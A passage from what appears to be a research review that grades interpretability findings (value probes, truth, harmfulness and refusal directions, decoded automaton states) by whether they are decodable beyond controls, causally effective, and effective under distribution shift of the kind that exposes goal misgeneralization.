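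2. **Decodable beyond controls.** The probe also beats simple rules and the relevant controls for memorisation, prior knowledge and the choice of data. Luo and colleagues' value probe reaches this grade in the grid, where it handled detours that defeated the distance rule, but less clearly in WebShop. Allchin's probes reach it on the automata where they could still read the state during random play.

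3. **Causally effective.** Changing the signal changes the output in the predicted direction, and by more than a suitable control edit does. Tiwari and colleagues' truth direction reaches this grade, although many of the features that best match it have little effect. Allchin's decoded state reaches it in the seven policies with extra training and in three of the five trained on reward alone. Luo and colleagues' Natural Value Transport edits reach it too, but they may change the model's information about the map as well as its values. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction reaches it for the model's judgement of harm, with the refusal direction as the comparison. Basu and colleagues' layer 23 direction barely reaches it, at strength 5.

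4. **Effective in new environments.** The same edit still has the predicted effect after a distribution shift of the kind that exposes goal misgeneralization. None of these studies reaches this grade. Luo and colleagues come closest, because they tested their edits on maps and shopping tasks that they had not used to fit them, but the new cases were of the same kind as the old ones. For a hazard signal, a researcher would have to identify it in the training mazes, then move the goal or change the pits' appearance, and check that editing the signal still changes whether the agent avoids the pits.
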